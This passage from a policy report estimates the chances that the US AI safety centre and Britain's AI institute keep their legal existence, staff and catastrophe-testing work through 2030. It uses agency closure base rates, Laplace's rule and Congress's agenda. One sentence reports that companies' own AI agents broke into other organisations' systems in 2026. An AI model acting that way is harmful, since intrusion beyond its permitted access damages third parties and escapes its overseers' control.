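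Even if that vote happens, the Senate would have very little time to act before the bills lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Their supporters would then have to start again under new committee chairs. Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November, and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can set the agenda in both houses, but most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes.

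The prospects for a law are therefore better than before the election, but uncertain. Few in Congress oppose giving the centre a statute, but members disagree about what to attach to it, above all whether federal rules should override state AI laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. This disagreement could hold up a law for the centre unless Congress passes that law separately. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to promote AI safety bills. The investigations board in the ROOT CAUSE Act would be a separate body and would not secure the centre's future.

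Democrats can help the centre without a new law. From January, their committees can demand its unpublished assessments, and their appropriators can propose more money for it.

### What a handful of closures can tell us

How likely is each body to last? The case histories suggest a gloomy answer, but they are a poor basis for a number. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, shows why. If something happened in k of n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at

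(k + 1)/(n + 2).

In effect this adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so that a tiny sample never produces a chance of 0% or 100%.

Three of the earlier cases had no founding statute: the White House health directorates (counted as one case), the Cyber Safety Review Board and Australia's Climate Commission. Governments closed or emptied all three. From this record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance that the next such body will be closed or emptied too.

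The arithmetic is right, but the rule applies only if the cases weren't chosen for how they ended, and these three are well known largely because they closed. Suppose 40 such units had faced a new government and only eight had closed. Counting all 40 would give an estimate of (8 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 21%, while counting only three famous closures would still give 80%. Counting all eight closures but no survivors would raise the estimate to 90%, which is even further off.

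Adding the two AI institutes, both of which survived a change of party, lowers the original figure from 4 of 5 (80%) to 4 of 7 (57%). The new figure isn't much more reliable, since anyone comparing these institutes in December 2026 has chosen them partly because they still exist.

### Starting from the base rates

Lewis's records cover whole groups of American agencies from their creation, so they avoid most of this problem. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and a reasonable test for the US centre is whether it survives the next president's first year. By the end of that year it would be just over six years old. For an executive-created agency that has already reached the age of three, Lewis's 2004 curve gives a 79% chance of lasting that long. His average closure rate of 3.8% a year gives 89%.

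Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. If it brings in a new governing party and the test comes a year later, in August 2030, the same two methods give 76% and 87%. Applying American rates to Britain is crude, but the British studies offer no simple yearly figure. Greasley and Hanretty did find that a change of party made no difference to British closures.

These rates need adjusting because Lewis left out very small units and counted some harmless reorganisations as deaths. The US centre has already changed its name twice and could easily change department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the energy, defence or state departments, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Moving the whole unit would count as survival here, but splitting its staff among other offices would not.

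Lewis found that agencies face extra risk under a president from a different party than the one that created them, and the US centre has been in that position since January 2025. A Democratic victory in 2028 would return its founding party to the White House, but the new president might prefer to build something larger and fold the centre into it.

### How AI differs from earlier risks

AI changes faster than the hazards most of these bodies dealt with. This gives the institutes a strong case for continuing, because last year's test may be useless, as the British staff discovered with GPT-6.2 Astra. The speed of change also makes neglect more damaging. Australia's Climate Change Authority shrank to five people and recovered years later. The science it had relied on was still largely valid by then. An AI testing team that lost its experts for three years would have to rebuild almost everything.

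AI failures have also become visible. Companies reported in 2026 that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's welfare department. In an American exit poll that November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That figure combines fear of dangerous AI with complaints about data centres' electricity use, so it is weak evidence of support for model testing.

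Incidents can save a risk-focused body. The accident in Longview helped the Chemical Safety Board, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening event could suddenly make lawmakers want a much bigger centre. But public demand for protection tends to fade, and governments often respond to an incident by creating something new. After the incidents of 2026, Trump asked companies for a voluntary safety pact in response, and days later he created the Super Intelligence Force while the centre still had no permanent director.

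AI companies support the institutes, but that support is conditional. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and backing. Government tests can reassure customers and find weaknesses before attackers do. The institutes are also easy for companies to support because neither can fine a company or block a release. If either gained that power, some of its supporters would probably become opponents. Companies can also withdraw access to their new models, and an institute without that access would lose much of its purpose even if it stayed open and kept its staff.

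Work on national security is probably the best protection either institute has. Both can tell their governments what foreign models can do and how much better criminals and hostile states are becoming at hacking. Few politicians of any party will want to give that up. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

The drawback is that security work could crowd out work on other risks, as civil defence and counterterrorism crowded out hurricane preparation at FEMA. Security officials might focus an AI testing unit on foreign models and cyberattacks, and drop research on whether people could lose control of AI. They would also tend to keep its results secret.

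### Estimates to 2030

The ranges in the table are this report's own estimates, made by adjusting the base rates using judgement, so they are not statistical confidence intervals. "Staff" means the body has at least half as many people as in December 2026. "Function" means it still tests leading new models for catastrophic dangers, whether or not it publishes the results.

| Chance of keeping | US AI centre, January 2030 | UK AI institute, August 2030, after a change of party |
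|---|---|---|
| Legal existence as a distinct unit | 70–85% | 75–90% |
| Staff | 55–75% | 65–85% |
| Catastrophe-focused function | 45–65% | 60–80% |

The estimated range for the US centre's survival is slightly below the base rate. The centre has support from both parties and its work is valuable to national security, but it is tiny, has no permanent head and may be losing its senior officials to the White House. The range for keeping its function is much lower, because so many of the earlier bodies continued to exist legally but lost their work. Kratsios's preference for standards and the halt to publication are further reasons for a lower estimate. If keeping its function also required publishing its assessments, the range would be lower still, perhaps 30–50%.

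The British institute has a slightly lower base rate because the period is longer. Its estimate should still be higher than the centre's because it is larger, produces work that ministers use, and has been through a change of party without visible damage. The upper end of the range allows for a new government leaving it alone, as Labour did, and the lower end allows for a spending cut, a merger into a regulator, or a governing party with no attachment to it.

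A statute would help the American centre only modestly. On Lewis's curve, an agency created by law would have an 85% chance of surviving the same period, compared with 79% for one created without a law. A statute did not keep the pandemic office staffed. A law like the AI Security and Innovation Act might add five to ten percentage points to the centre's chance of existing in 2030, but only a few to its chance of doing catastrophe-focused work. A clause like FEMA's, or fee income that outlasted the next election, would add more.

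Several events before 2029 should move these estimates:

- A permanent director who stays for more than a year would raise the US centre's chances on staff and function. A third departure in quick succession would lower them.
- If the centre starts publishing its assessments again, or companies' safety documents begin to credit it with finding weaknesses, its function is healthier than it looks now.
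- An appropriation well above $10 million would matter more than a higher authorised sum, which Congress need not provide. The loan covers only two years, so a flat budget afterwards would amount to a cut.
- If the three officials move to the White House for good and nobody replaces them in the Commerce Department, the centre is more likely to disappear with this administration.
- In Britain, a leading AI company's refusal to share a model before release would threaten the institute's function at once, even if its budget kept growing.
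- The British parties' manifestos will show whether the institute still has support on both sides. A promise to create an AI regulator could be good or bad news, depending on whether the testing team would keep its own budget and leadership.
- Two years without a serious AI incident would be welcome, but they would also test whether either government will pay for the work when voters are thinking about something else.
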